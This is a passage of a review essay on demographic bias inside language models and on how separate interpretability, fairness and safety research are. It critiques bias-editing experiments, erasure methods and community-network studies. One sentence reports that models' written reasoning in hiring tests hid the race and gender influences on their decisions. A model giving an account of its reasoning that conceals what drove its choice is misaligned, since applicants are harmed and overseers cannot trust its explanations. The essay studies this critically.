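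Predicting bias from a model's internals is harder. Karvonen and Marks looked for SAE features related to race or gender that influenced a model's yes-or-no answer in the simple test. Models with more of these features seemed to become more biased in the realistic test, but they drew no firm conclusion because they had few models and many ways to run the analysis. In the mortgage study, SAEs yielded no race features in Gemma-3 12B, although steering along a race direction could reverse the model's decisions.

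### Whether equal interview rates are the right aim

Karvonen and Marks treat a gap in either direction as a fault, as do Gao and colleagues, who argue that a screen should not favor any group. The employer in these tests had explicitly asked for decisions that ignore race and gender, though someone who supports preferential treatment for disadvantaged groups might see a moderate gap in favor of Black candidates as acceptable or even desirable. Whatever the right policy is, a model is hard to supervise if it departs from that policy and its reasoning doesn't show this.

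Equal rates can also hide unequal treatment of individuals. In Gao and colleagues' audit, Llama-3.1-8B favored Black candidates by 3.0 points overall, but changing the name changed its decision in 15% of pairs. Most of those changes cancelled out, because some favored the Black candidate and others the White one. So even with a net gap below one point after the edit, many decisions could still depend on the name. Some may depend on the particular name rather than on race, but an applicant can still be rejected because of it.

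A more basic objection is that a screen can treat groups equally and still choose badly. One that picked candidates at random would pass the name-swap test on average. To measure how well models choose, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, built pairs of résumés in which one candidate clearly met more of a job's requirements. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the better candidate 96% of the time, but many models did worse, especially when the résumés were similar. When two candidates were equally qualified, models often chose one instead of declining to choose.

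Karvonen and Marks have no such measure. Their résumés come with no record of who was qualified, so nobody can calculate a true-positive-rate gap, and MMLU scores are little guide to the quality of hiring decisions. This limitation matters most for Gemma-3 12B, whose interview rate changed so much. Running the edited models on Castleman and colleagues' pairs would show whether the models still recognise the stronger candidate.

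### When group membership is relevant

Some fairness researchers object to the aim of ignoring race and gender altogether. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 reward treating all groups alike. Karvonen and Marks took their race and gender directions from the scenarios in one of these benchmarks. Wang and colleagues argue that a fair model must sometimes distinguish between groups. The US military draft, for instance, applies only to men. In hiring, a shop that bans headwear may have to make an exception for a hijab but not for a baseball cap. They also found that existing methods of reducing bias can make models worse at recognising such differences.

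Removing the gender direction could have the same effect, and MMLU would be a poor test for it. But the objection is weaker when the edit is used narrowly. Karvonen and Marks say they want to stop race and gender from influencing particular decisions, not remove the concepts from the model. The edit is applied while the model runs, so an employer could switch it on for screening résumés and off for a question about employment law. It would work poorly for a task that combines the two, such as screening for a job in which the law permits a preference.

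*Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (October 2026) offers an alternative for those tasks, which is to ask a model to identify the relevant differences first and then make its decision. Across ten models and four benchmarks, this worked better than asking for both at once. The paper suggests that models can often identify the differences but default to equal treatment because it is simpler. If so, hiding group membership would remove information that the first step needs.

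### Few signs of adoption

There is little public evidence that employers or model developers use these edits in hiring. *Fairness Pruning* (July 2026) describes interventions on activations as a newer approach to bias that is less widely adopted than older ones. One obstacle is that an employer using a commercial model through its ordinary interface can change the prompt but not the activations, so the developer would have to make the edit. Castleman and colleagues suspect that many organisations screen applicants with general-purpose models they have not adapted.

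According to Gao and colleagues, a federal judge in California ruled in June 2026 that the software company Workday must face class-action claims that its screening tools discriminated against Black, female and older applicants. Karvonen and Marks tested only two races and two genders, and did not test age. Their method would need new directions and new tests for each additional characteristic.

Developers may also reduce these gaps through ordinary training. Gao and colleagues found no significant racial or gender gap in OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, and suggest that better post-training explains this. But their test left out the culture pages and strict selection rules that had exposed bias in seemingly fair models a year earlier, so GPT-5.4-mini might still show bias under those conditions.

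## How separate the research communities are

Karvonen and Marks applied methods from safety-motivated interpretability to a hiring problem that also concerns fairness researchers. How unusual this was depends on how much contact the two groups otherwise have. Researchers have described a split between NLP interpretability and safety-motivated interpretability, and others have measured a wider divide between AI safety and AI ethics research. The existing measurements give only indirect evidence of how separate interpretability and fairness research are.

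### Two groups with one subject

Saphra and Wiegreffe, who had both worked in NLP interpretability, describe the split as a historical accident. By 2016, academics were publishing analyses of how neural networks represent grammar and meaning. BlackboxNLP soon became one of the most popular workshops at any ACL conference, and in 2020 ACL gave interpretability its own track at the main conference. These researchers trained probes, studied individual neurons and attention heads, and argued about whether correlations could explain a model's behaviour.

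Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020 for work on networks that classify images. Researchers usually explained such a network's decision by highlighting the pixels that mattered most, a method that was attracting growing criticism. Olah wanted a name for the alternative, tracing the computation through the network's neurons and weights, which was new in computer vision. In 2021 the research programme, by then at Anthropic, turned to language models, where the language researchers around ACL already had similar aims. Their work was easy to overlook, since over three times as many papers at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2020 cited the computer-vision conference CVPR as cited any ACL conference.

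Many people who joined the new programme came from outside language research, and some from outside machine learning. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their results on the forums LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, in chat groups and at invitation-only workshops. Some opposed academic publication because they thought it would speed up the development of dangerous systems. Many academics were therefore unaware of the new group, and its members may have taken the academics' absence from the forums as a lack of interest.

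When the safety-motivated group began publishing at conferences, academics complained that it was rediscovering their results. In 2023 Belinkov praised a paper on controlling models' representations to improve fairness and safety, but wrote that it ignored about five years of research on those topics. Another academic, Jacob Andreas, joked about the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". The two groups also disagreed about who deserved credit for activation patching.

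Saphra and Wiegreffe collected these complaints from social media, and all of them come from one side, so they cannot show how often researchers overlooked earlier work. The similarity between the methods is easier to check. For example, sparse autoencoders and probes face the same objection, that a model may not use what they detect. By 2022 even Neel Nanda, a leading safety-motivated researcher, distinguished mechanistic interpretability from the rest of the field by its culture and "research taste" rather than its techniques.

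### Convergence between the interpretability groups

In 2024 Saphra and Wiegreffe saw several signs that the groups were coming together. Academics had started to call their work "mechanistic", partly because the label attracted students and funding. Established academics often spoke at the safety-motivated group's meetings, and the group's members were submitting more papers to general machine-learning conferences. They still rarely submitted to ACL venues, although Belinkov had publicly invited them and BlackboxNLP had held a panel about the divide in 2023. ACL had since changed a preprint rule that had discouraged some of them.

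That gap has narrowed. The proceedings of the following year's workshop, ACL's *The 8th BlackboxNLP Workshop* (2025), list mechanistic interpretability first among its topics. The organisers ran a competition to locate circuits, the groups of components that carry out a particular task. The programme also included a software library for finding circuits. Two of its four authors, Jack Lindsey and Emmanuel Ameisen, work at Anthropic. In November 2026 Saphra and Elazar published *Understanding AI from the Inside* with a researcher from Anthropic and others from both traditions. They write that previously scattered communities have "increasingly converged" under the term "mechanistic interpretability".

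Work under that label is also well established at ACL itself. *Position* (2026), a critique of explainability research, counted 108 papers on interpretability or explainability among the 1,978 accepted at ACL, compared with 79 among 2,871 at CVPR. Mechanistic work made up a larger share of these papers at ACL than at CVPR. The term spread more slowly in standard academic indexes. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) reports a Web of Science search that found three publications for 2022, nine for 2023 and 23 for 2024, though such an index misses the forums where much of the early work appeared.

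Both groups still hold their own meetings. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno's *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability* presents the workshop's third edition, for ICML 2026, and reports that over 600 people attended the second. The ninth BlackboxNLP (2026) took place in Budapest in October, alongside one of the main language conferences. Some people attend both workshops, so holding them separately is weaker evidence of a split than the separate forums were before 2023.

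The two interpretability groups seem to have come together mainly over methods and safety, with fairness playing little visible part. BlackboxNLP accepted 28 full papers and 26 extended abstracts in 2025. Only one title mentions fairness and none mentions gender or race, while at least six concern safety topics such as jailbreaks, hidden triggers and models that flatter their users. Titles are a crude guide, since a paper on steering or probing may use gender as its example. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* has the same emphasis, and none of its many section headings mentions fairness or demographic bias.

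### Who writes papers with whom

Researchers have done more quantitative work on the wider divide between safety and ethics. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They used keywords and then a language model to select 6,442 papers on safety or ethics, a third of them from ACL venues. A paper with only safety keywords counts as "pure safety", one with only ethics keywords as "pure ethics", and one with both as "mixed". An author's label combines the scores of all their papers. They then linked authors who had written a paper together, leaving out the 78% with only one paper in the collection.

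Roytburg and Miller report that 83.1% of collaborations stay within safety or within ethics. Random pairing would give about half, because the two sides have similar numbers of links. Some of this difference comes from the labelling itself, because two people who write all their papers together always get the same label, whatever the papers are about. To test significance, Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels among authors, which removes this built-in similarity from the shuffled data but not from the real data. Shuffling the papers' labels and then recalculating the authors' labels would be a fairer test.

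The figure is also weaker evidence about specialists than it seems. Of the 4,564 authors in the network, 27% are pure safety, 22% are pure ethics and 51% are mixed. Roytburg and Miller describe the 83.1% as collaborations between people who work exclusively on one side. But by their definition, a pure safety author and a pure ethics author cannot have written a paper together, because that paper would need to have only safety keywords and also only ethics keywords. Without the mixed authors, every link would be within one side and the figure would be 100%.

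The published rates suggest what happened. Among links that involve a safety author, 73.5% are with another safety author, and the corresponding rate for ethics is 68.2%. For every link between the sides, there are therefore 0.735 / 0.265 = 2.77 links within safety and 0.682 / 0.318 = 2.14 within ethics. The overall share of links within a side is then

(2.77 + 2.14) / (2.77 + 2.14 + 1) = 0.831

This matches the published total exactly, so there is no third category. The calculation apparently assigned each author who had published on both subjects to one side, so the 83.1% includes many such people.

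The mixed label is unreliable too. The safety keywords include "testing" and "validation", which could appear in almost any technical paper. In a trial on 75 unrelated papers, the safety list matched 41% and the ethics list 56%. The language model later removed irrelevant papers, but the labels of the remaining papers still depend on these lists. Some of the mixed authors have probably worked in only one field, so the 51%, like the 83.1%, is a poor measure of how separate the fields are.

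Roytburg and Miller also conclude that contact between the fields depends on a few people. They found the shortest chain of co-authors between each safety author and each ethics author, then counted how many of these chains pass through the 5% of authors with the most links. The table compares this count with those from two random versions of the network, one with shuffled labels and one with rewired links.

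| Best-connected authors removed | Real network | Labels shuffled | Links rewired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| 100 | 81.8% | 77.5% | 44.2% |
| 200 | 50.8% | 47.5% | 18.3% |

A few authors link most of the chains, but they would link nearly as many if the labels were shuffled, because prolific authors connect most people in this network whatever their subjects. Roytburg and Miller say that removing such authors damages the real network much faster than the randomized ones. Their figures for the top 5% show the reverse. The real network declines slightly more slowly than the one with shuffled labels and much more slowly than the one with rewired links. The abstract also attributes these connections to 5% of papers, although the results concern authors, and so does the version published with the IASEAI conference in July (Roytburg and Miller, 2026).

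Their best evidence of separation is the number of co-authorship steps between researchers. Co-authors are one step apart, and a co-author's co-author is two steps away. Five or fewer steps connect 16.9% of pairs with one safety author and one ethics author, compared with 21.5% when the safety and ethics labels are shuffled. The difference is statistically significant, but the figures for pairs within the same field make it harder to interpret.

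| Steps allowed | Safety–safety | Ethics–ethics | Safety–ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

At five steps, an ethics author is more likely to be connected to a safety author than to another ethics author. The ethics network is sparse throughout, which explains part of the distance between the fields. At seven steps, the gap between cross-field pairs and the average for same-field pairs is no longer statistically significant. The fields are therefore separated at short distances, but much less sharply than the "schism" that Roytburg and Miller describe.

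### Whether papers discuss the other field

Researchers can engage with another field's ideas without co-writing papers with its members. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) looked for such engagement in the text of 3,555 papers. The 1,775 ethics papers are the proceedings of FAccT and AIES since 2018. The 1,780 safety papers, which include preprints, come from an earlier collection and from 35 laboratories and individual researchers.

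A language model, GPT-6 Luna, scored each paper from 1 to 4 on engagement and integration. Engagement measures how directly a paper addresses the other field's positions or the tensions between the fields. Integration measures how far it combines the two fields' concerns. Scores of 3 and 4 count as high, and the papers fall into four groups according to whether each score is high or low. The groups shown here exclude 19 papers whose full text was unavailable.

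| | Low integration | High integration |
|---|---|---|
| Low engagement | Disengagement: 3,373 papers | Coexistence: 72 |
| High engagement | Confrontation: 32 | Bridging: 59 |

Disengaged papers make up 95.4% of the total, but the label suggests more isolation than the scoring can establish. A quarter of the ethics papers and 40% of the safety papers refer to the other field at least in passing, and most of these still count as disengaged. Under the model's instructions, using the other field's concepts, methods or topics is also not engagement by itself. A paper that erased gender from a language model would count as disengaged unless it also discussed what ethics researchers think or how the fields relate. Most experiments on bias in model internals would probably count as disengaged too, even those that apply a method from one field to a problem from the other.

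The 95.4% figure also has no baseline. Technical papers seldom discuss a neighbouring field's priorities, so it might be ordinary for any two specialities. A comparison between, say, computer vision and language research would show whether safety and ethics are unusually far apart.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked the model's scores on 172 papers it had placed in the three smaller groups and on 100 of the disengaged ones. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. They then read the model's reasons wherever they disagreed with it and changed their own scores when persuaded, which raised kappa to 0.68 and 0.62. Because the model's reasons influenced their revised scores, the later figures are not an independent check. Scoring errors may have added papers to the small groups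 or removed papers from them, but would have to be very common to overturn the large disengaged majority.

In the study's comparison of methods, most approaches from mechanistic interpretability, including sparse autoencoders and circuit analysis, appear only among the safety papers. Participatory methods and intersectional fairness, which considers characteristics such as race and gender in combination, appear only among the ethics papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh later soften the first claim, writing that ethics researchers have not yet widely adopted circuit analysis and that both fields use autoencoders. The ethics examples they cite use other kinds of autoencoder to study bias in representations, so they aren't evidence that sparse autoencoders appear in FAccT or AIES papers. Both fields use older ways of explaining decisions, such as highlighting the inputs that influenced them.

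Papers that engage with the other field tend to address questions about values more than technical ones. Moral reasoning is a subject of 31% of the bridging papers and 10% of the disengaged ones. None of the bridging papers deals with robustness against attacks, a subject of 20% of the disengaged papers. The next table gives the categories closest to research on bias in model internals, with the range across the three smaller groups in the second column.

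| Subject of the paper | Three smaller groups | Disengaged papers |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, exclusion or toxicity as a risk | 42–50% | 35% |
| Methods for fairness, justice or inclusive design | 18–25% | 30% |
| Methods for transparency or interpretability | 3–10% | 19% |

These papers often name discrimination as a harm but less often offer a way to measure it, reduce it or examine it inside a model. The individual differences in this table are not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, though they are in the same direction in all three groups. This may be because researchers who build such methods have little reason to write about the relationship between safety and ethics. The scoring would then miss practical cooperation and mostly capture debate about the fields.

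The language of safety and ethics papers has become more similar over the years, mainly because safety papers have moved closer to the typical ethics paper. This might reflect shared interests, but Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that AI writing tools may also have made the prose in both fields more uniform.

### Research on bias that falls between the categories

Neither count compares interpretability with fairness. Both studies treat interpretability as one part of AI safety and fairness as one part of AI ethics, so a gap between the larger fields may come from other subjects, such as existential risk or labour rights. NLP interpretability fits this division especially badly, because many of its researchers study model internals without starting from safety or ethics concerns.

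Roytburg and Miller count "interpretability" as a safety keyword and "gender bias" and "debiasing" as ethics keywords, so a paper on gender bias inside a network is likely to be one of their 609 mixed papers, which make up 9.5% of the collection. They recommend using mechanistic interpretability for the audits that ethics researchers want, but they do not separate existing studies of bias in model internals from papers that are mixed for other reasons, such as a paper on hate speech that mentions testing.

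Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's study is limited by which papers they collected. Their ethics papers include *Bias in Bios*, which appeared at the conference now called FAccT, but not *Null It Out*, which used the same biographies to test gender erasure and appeared at ACL. An ACL paper could be included only as a safety paper, through the earlier collection or through one of the listed laboratories or researchers. The study can therefore show that sparse autoencoders are rare at FAccT and AIES, but not that they are rare in fairness research as a whole.

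A large part of that research appears at ACL venues. *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem* (2025), a review of ten years of work on bias in AI, searched ACL papers first and then added FAccT, NeurIPS and AAAI, for a total of 189 papers. *Social Bias in Multilingual Language Models* (2025) cites several papers from a workshop on gender bias in language technology, whose fifth edition met in Bangkok. Researchers who study bias and researchers who study model internals can meet at the same ACL conferences, which may help explain why so many of the early studies came from there. Some of them also review for the same workshop. The reviewers for BlackboxNLP in 2025 included Gyevnár and Hila Gonen, who had shown how much gender bias survives in debiased word vectors.

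A direct measurement of how separate the communities are would have to label fairness and interpretability separately, cover ACL venues as well as FAccT and AIES, and count citations in both directions. Roytburg and Miller used co-authorship rather than citations because a citation can be a passing mention and is harder to interpret. Forum posts, such as Marks's 2024 post about SHIFT, would also matter, but both studies leave them out.

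## Which authors, tools and datasets crossed between the communities

Without a count of citations between fairness and interpretability research, the best evidence of contact is the history of particular methods, datasets and people. The table compares seven studies and classifies each one's field by its lead authors' background, as Saphra and Wiegreffe do. The last column names authors who worked on demographic bias more than once.

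| Study | Lead authors' field | Venue | What it borrowed | What others took from it | Who returned to bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probes on tweets, 2018 | NLP | EMNLP | Tweets labelled by dialect | Testing erasure with a new attacker | Elazar and Goldberg, most recently in 2026 |
| Mediation analysis in GPT-2, 2020 | NLP interpretability | NeurIPS | Mediation analysis, counterfactual fairness, a list of professions | Activation patching | Belinkov, in 2022 |
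| INLP, 2020 | NLP | ACL | Bias in Bios | Erasure as a test of what a model uses | Ravfogel, Elazar and Goldberg, most recently in 2026 |
| LEACE, 2023 | Open-model research, with NLP | NeurIPS | Bias in Bios, linear guardedness | An exact erasure formula | Ravfogel, most recently in 2026 |
| SHIFT, 2024 | Safety-motivated interpretability | ICLR | Bias in Bios | A test for sparse autoencoders | Marks and Mueller, in 2025 |
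| Patching in clinical text, 2025 | Medical NLP | Findings of EMNLP | Activation patching | Too recent to tell | Ahsan and Wallace, in 2025 |
| Race and gender directions in hiring, 2025 | Safety-motivated interpretability | Preprint | Résumé audits, affine concept editing | A résumé test | Marks, after SHIFT |

None of the seven papers appeared at FAccT or AIES, although three used data from a fairness conference. These researchers took data and definitions from fairness research, but their tools were used mostly by other people who study model internals.

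### Activation patching and its lost origin

Vig and colleagues presented gender bias as a case study for a method that could trace other effects too. Its best-known later use was in a 2022 paper by Kevin Meng and others, known as ROME, which located where GPT models store facts, such as the city in which a landmark stands, and then edited them. Belinkov co-authored both papers.

In a 2022 guide to interpretability, Neel Nanda credited ROME with activation patching. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that Vig and colleagues and, separately, Atticus Geiger and colleagues had applied the technique to neural networks two years earlier. Nanda's guide also classified patching as mechanistic interpretability, but not ROME, which uses it. One likely reason for the misattribution is that popular introductions to mechanistic interpretability often start their history of language-model research in 2021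 or 2022, after both original studies.

Specialists have partly corrected the record. Heimersheim and Nanda's 2024 guide to patching lists "causal mediation analysis" among the technique's other names. Nanda and Geiger also helped organise a workshop on mechanistic interpretability at ICML that year.

*What Changed?*, a paper at the 2022 workshop on gender bias in language technology, brought Vig and colleagues' method back to the study of demographic bias by applying it to models before and after debiasing. It found that the attention heads with the largest effects were in different layers in different models, and that debiased models distributed their attention differently over words such as "driver" and "housekeeper".

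*Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* uses patching to change a patient's gender in generated clinical text, and describes its methods as tools from mechanistic interpretability. David Bau co-authored both this paper and ROME. Researchers first used patching to study gender in sentences about nurses, and returned to gender five years later, after a period of research on facts. Chandna and colleagues also present their search for biased connections as mechanistic interpretability.

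The fairness principle in the 2020 study, that a system should treat similar individuals similarly, did not spread with the tool. Researchers don't need that principle to study where a model stores the location of a landmark.

Concept erasure moved between the communities in a similar way, but faster. Belrose co-authored LEACE, which removed gender from biographies, and later a paper on affine concept editing, which controlled whether a chat model refuses a request. Karvonen and Marks took affine editing from that safety problem and applied it to race and gender in hiring. They acknowledge the connection with INLP and LEACE, but in their review of earlier work they cite the GPT-2 study only as evidence that language models are biased and don't mention its method.

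Karvonen and Marks also borrow a method from economists, who had long tested employers by sending out résumés that differed only in the applicant's name. They cite a well-known audit of this kind from 2003. Safety researchers used their experiment's results as an example of a model whose written reasoning hides what influenced its decision.

### How Bias in Bios became a benchmark

Bias in Bios has been reused for longer than any other dataset in this history. De-Arteaga and colleagues presented it at a fairness conference in 2019, and researchers later used it to test INLP, R-LACE, LEACE and SHIFT. It suits these tests because each biography is labeled with both profession and gender, so researchers can try to remove information about one and check whether information about the other remains.

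Over time, these researchers changed how they measured success. The INLP and LEACE papers still reported the true-positive-rate gap, which De-Arteaga and colleagues had used to connect the classifier with hiring. For SHIFT, Marks and colleagues reported the classifier's accuracy at naming professions on a balanced test set, because they wanted to know whether they could remove a signal the developer had not intended.

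Karvonen, Marks and others automated the SHIFT experiment in late 2024. It is now one of the tests in SAEBench, a 2025 benchmark for comparing sparse autoencoders. The score is

(accuracy after switching features off − original accuracy) / (best achievable accuracy − original accuracy)

where the best achievable accuracy comes from a classifier trained on data without the unwanted correlation. For the original SHIFT experiment, the score would be (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9) = 0.86.

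A high score means that the autoencoder represents gender and profession with separate features. The benchmark's designers did not intend the score to predict how a hiring system would treat women, and it is weak evidence of that. They run the same test on product reviews, where the two signals are the kind of product and the customer's rating, so the link between gender and profession is only one example of an unwanted correlation.

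At least one theoretical result was useful in the other direction. Fair PCA is a method for simplifying data while hiding a protected attribute. *LEACE* shows that Fair PCA, with suitable settings, guarantees linear guardedness, as do two earlier erasure methods from language research. Someone who uses Fair PCA to build a fairer classifier therefore has a proof that it hides the attribute from linear classifiers, though the proof doesn't cover nonlinear ones.

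### Authors who came back to the subject

The LEACE team came from EleutherAI, a nonprofit that develops open language models, and from Bar-Ilan University, ETH Zürich and the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton. Their paper opens by citing both fairness and interpretability as reasons for erasure, and few other papers in this history give the two aims equal weight.

Much of the continuity comes from researchers who started at Bar-Ilan. Elazar and Goldberg published the tweet experiments in 2018, worked with Ravfogel on INLP in 2020, and were still erasing gender from biographies in 2026. Ravfogel contributed to R-LACE, LEACE, SPLINCE and the nonlinear eraser of October 2026. The main contribution of most of these papers, though, is a better erasure method, and gender is one of the properties used to test it. They do not cover the consequences for applicants or patients.

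After co-authoring the SHIFT paper, Aaron Mueller worked more directly on bias, studying stereotypes with Zhengyang Shan. They presented the results in 2026 at EACL, a European computational linguistics conference. Belinkov's 2022 project with Orgad and Goldfarb-Tarrant is the clearest case of specialists from both communities working on one experiment.

Fairness researchers who moved towards model internals are harder to find. De-Arteaga's later survey of explainable AI, for example, examines explanations offered to people and does not involve studying a network's internals.

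At least one argument about fairness has nevertheless used evidence from model internals. In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) investigated why chat models seem unbiased when asked directly about race but show stereotypes in word-association tasks. They found that training a model to follow human values strengthened these implicit stereotypes. When the context was ambiguous, models with this training represented race less in their early layers than versions without it. The researchers suggest that when a model does not represent race, its safeguards are not triggered. Steering the models to represent race more strongly reduced the bias.

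Karvonen and Marks made hiring decisions more equal by suppressing racial information, but Sun and colleagues' result complicates the case for erasure. The tasks are too different for the results to contradict each other. The racial meaning of the words is part of the question in a word-association task, while employers have no legitimate reason to consider race when screening résumés for most jobs. Sun and colleagues' result still provides evidence from inside the models for some fairness researchers' view that ignoring group membership is not always the fairest policy.

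People outside both fields have also used the tools. Buckmann and Tripathy (2026) wrote the mortgage study *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*. They work at the Bank of England but do not write on its behalf. They argue that tests of high-stakes systems should cover representations as well as outputs.

### Demographic bias in two reviews of the field

Several of these authors have since helped write general reviews of interpretability, which show what they and their colleagues consider its central problems. The November 2026 review *Understanding AI from the Inside* involved Elazar and, as a senior adviser, Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, who worked on LEACE. It has sections on amnesic probing and concept erasure, in a chapter about safety applications, but none on demographic bias.

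That is partly a matter of scope, since the review is about whether understanding models makes them safer. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), whose co-authors include Biderman, Bau, Geiger and Nanda, has a broader aim. It names five practical goals: monitoring AI systems for dangerous thinking, modifying their mechanisms, predicting their behaviour, improving their training and use, and extracting knowledge from them. Editing a hiring model would fit under the second, but none of the headings mentions fairness or demographic bias. The closest is about detecting "unsafe or unethical" cognition.

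The headings show that the methods are better established in the field than the problem of bias, though they don't show how often either review uses bias as an example. Two headings in the 2025 review also concern difficulties familiar from the tweet experiments: probes need carefully chosen data, and they detect correlations, not causes.

### Workshops and conferences

In December 2020 Vig and colleagues presented their study of gender bias in GPT-2 at NeurIPS. The same conference hosted a workshop on a closely related subject. Dieng, Schrouff and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Fairness through the Lens of Causality and Interpretability*, asked which interpretability tools could help detect bias and build fair systems. Matt Kusner, whose definition of counterfactual fairness had influenced the GPT-2 study, was one of the workshop's organisers, and Moritz Hardt gave the tutorial.

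However, the listed talks hardly touched on network internals. Only two titles mention interpretability, those of Jon Kleinberg's talk on simplicity and fairness guarantees and a talk on formal languages for interpretability and detecting bias. The published programme does not list the posters, some of which may have dealt with internals more directly. The organisers described interpretability as a "user-first approach" that makes algorithms more transparent so that people can align them with their values, whereas for Vig and colleagues it meant finding out which neurons and attention heads produced a pronoun.

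The workshop might have become a regular meeting place for the two fields, but it continued without this theme after one year. *Algorithmic Fairness through the Lens of Causality and Robustness (AFCR) 2021* (Schrouff, Dieng and colleagues, 2021) introduced an edition that paired causality with robustness, and three of the original organisers stayed on for it. The description of the following year's NeurIPS workshop, *Algorithmic Fairness through the Lens of Causality and Privacy*, lists interpretability only as one of several desirable properties of a trustworthy model.

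The workshops around ACL have been more useful. *What Changed?* appeared at the workshop on gender bias, and Chintam and colleagues, who retrained GPT-2's attention heads, presented their work at BlackboxNLP in 2023. Both studies built on the GPT-2 experiments, and both teams could choose between a workshop on bias and one on model internals within the same group of conferences. Safety-motivated researchers rarely submitted to ACL venues, so they were less likely to encounter this overlap.

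FAccT is the main fairness conference, and it is growing quickly. It accepted 218 of 812 submissions in 2025, as FAccT (2025) reports, and 325 of 985 in 2026. Its organisers sort papers into six areas, none of which is interpretability. FAccT (2026) gives the numbers for that year's accepted papers:

| Main area | Papers |
|---|---|
| Evaluations and evaluation practices | 115 |
| Experiences and interactions | 78 |
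| Power and practice | 40 |
| System development and deployment | 32 |
| Law and policy | 30 |
| Normative foundations and implications | 30 |

A study of bias inside a network could fall under evaluations or system development, so such papers cannot be counted from these figures. The evaluations tag is especially broad. More than half of the 2025 submissions used it, and that year's chairs complained that it had become uninformative. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that circuit analysis and sparse autoencoders appear only among safety papers, which is better evidence that internals methods are rare at FAccT. The areas do show the conference's priorities. A large share of the programme goes to people's experiences, power, law and ethics, so an interpretability researcher whose main result is a better erasure formula may reasonably expect more interest elsewhere.

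More recent contacts include an evening in Montréal for conference participants and the local AI safety community, listed among the social events of FAccT (2026). EleutherAI took part through a coalition with Hugging Face and the University of Edinburgh that works on flawed evaluations of AI, and the coalition also gave a tutorial. This connects an organisation behind LEACE with the fairness conference, but on evaluation, where FAccT is already strongest.

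### What bias researchers take from interpretability

Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024), in *From Insights to Actions*, measured how interpretability influences language technology research as a whole. They built a network of 185,384 papers from every paper at the ACL and EMNLP conferences from 2018 to 2023, the papers these cite, and the papers that cite them. They also surveyed 138 researchers and practitioners, 61% of whom did not work on interpretability.

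In the survey, 72% of respondents called interpretability and analysis very important for work on bias, compared with 63% for work on reasoning. People who care about interpretability were probably more likely to respond, and 41% of respondents were doctoral students. Respondents who worked in interpretability and analysis were less convinced than others that it had sped up progress in the field.

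Citations are more direct evidence of what researchers use. Mosbach and colleagues examined 456 papers from outside interpretability that relied heavily on at least one of the ten most cited interpretability papers. Over a third proposed new methods, which counts against the complaint that interpretability never leads to anything practical. These included many methods for reducing bias.

However, the papers on those methods mostly cited datasets for measuring stereotypes, such as CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet. Mosbach and colleagues count these as interpretability and analysis because their definition includes any work that aims at a deeper understanding of a model's behaviour or its inner workings. A researcher can use both datasets without examining a model's activations. The broad definition may have affected the survey too, since a respondent who values stereotype tests could call interpretability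 and analysis very important for work on bias.

The study also leaves out BlackboxNLP, forum posts and papers that appeared only at machine-learning conferences, unless an ACL or EMNLP paper cited them or they cited one. It therefore covers INLP better than the work of safety-motivated researchers. Mosbach and colleagues recommend that interpretability researchers produce findings others can act on, and give work that makes language systems fairer as one example. Respondents also asked for more collaboration with experts in other fields and more studies with users, neither of which features in most experiments on bias in model internals.
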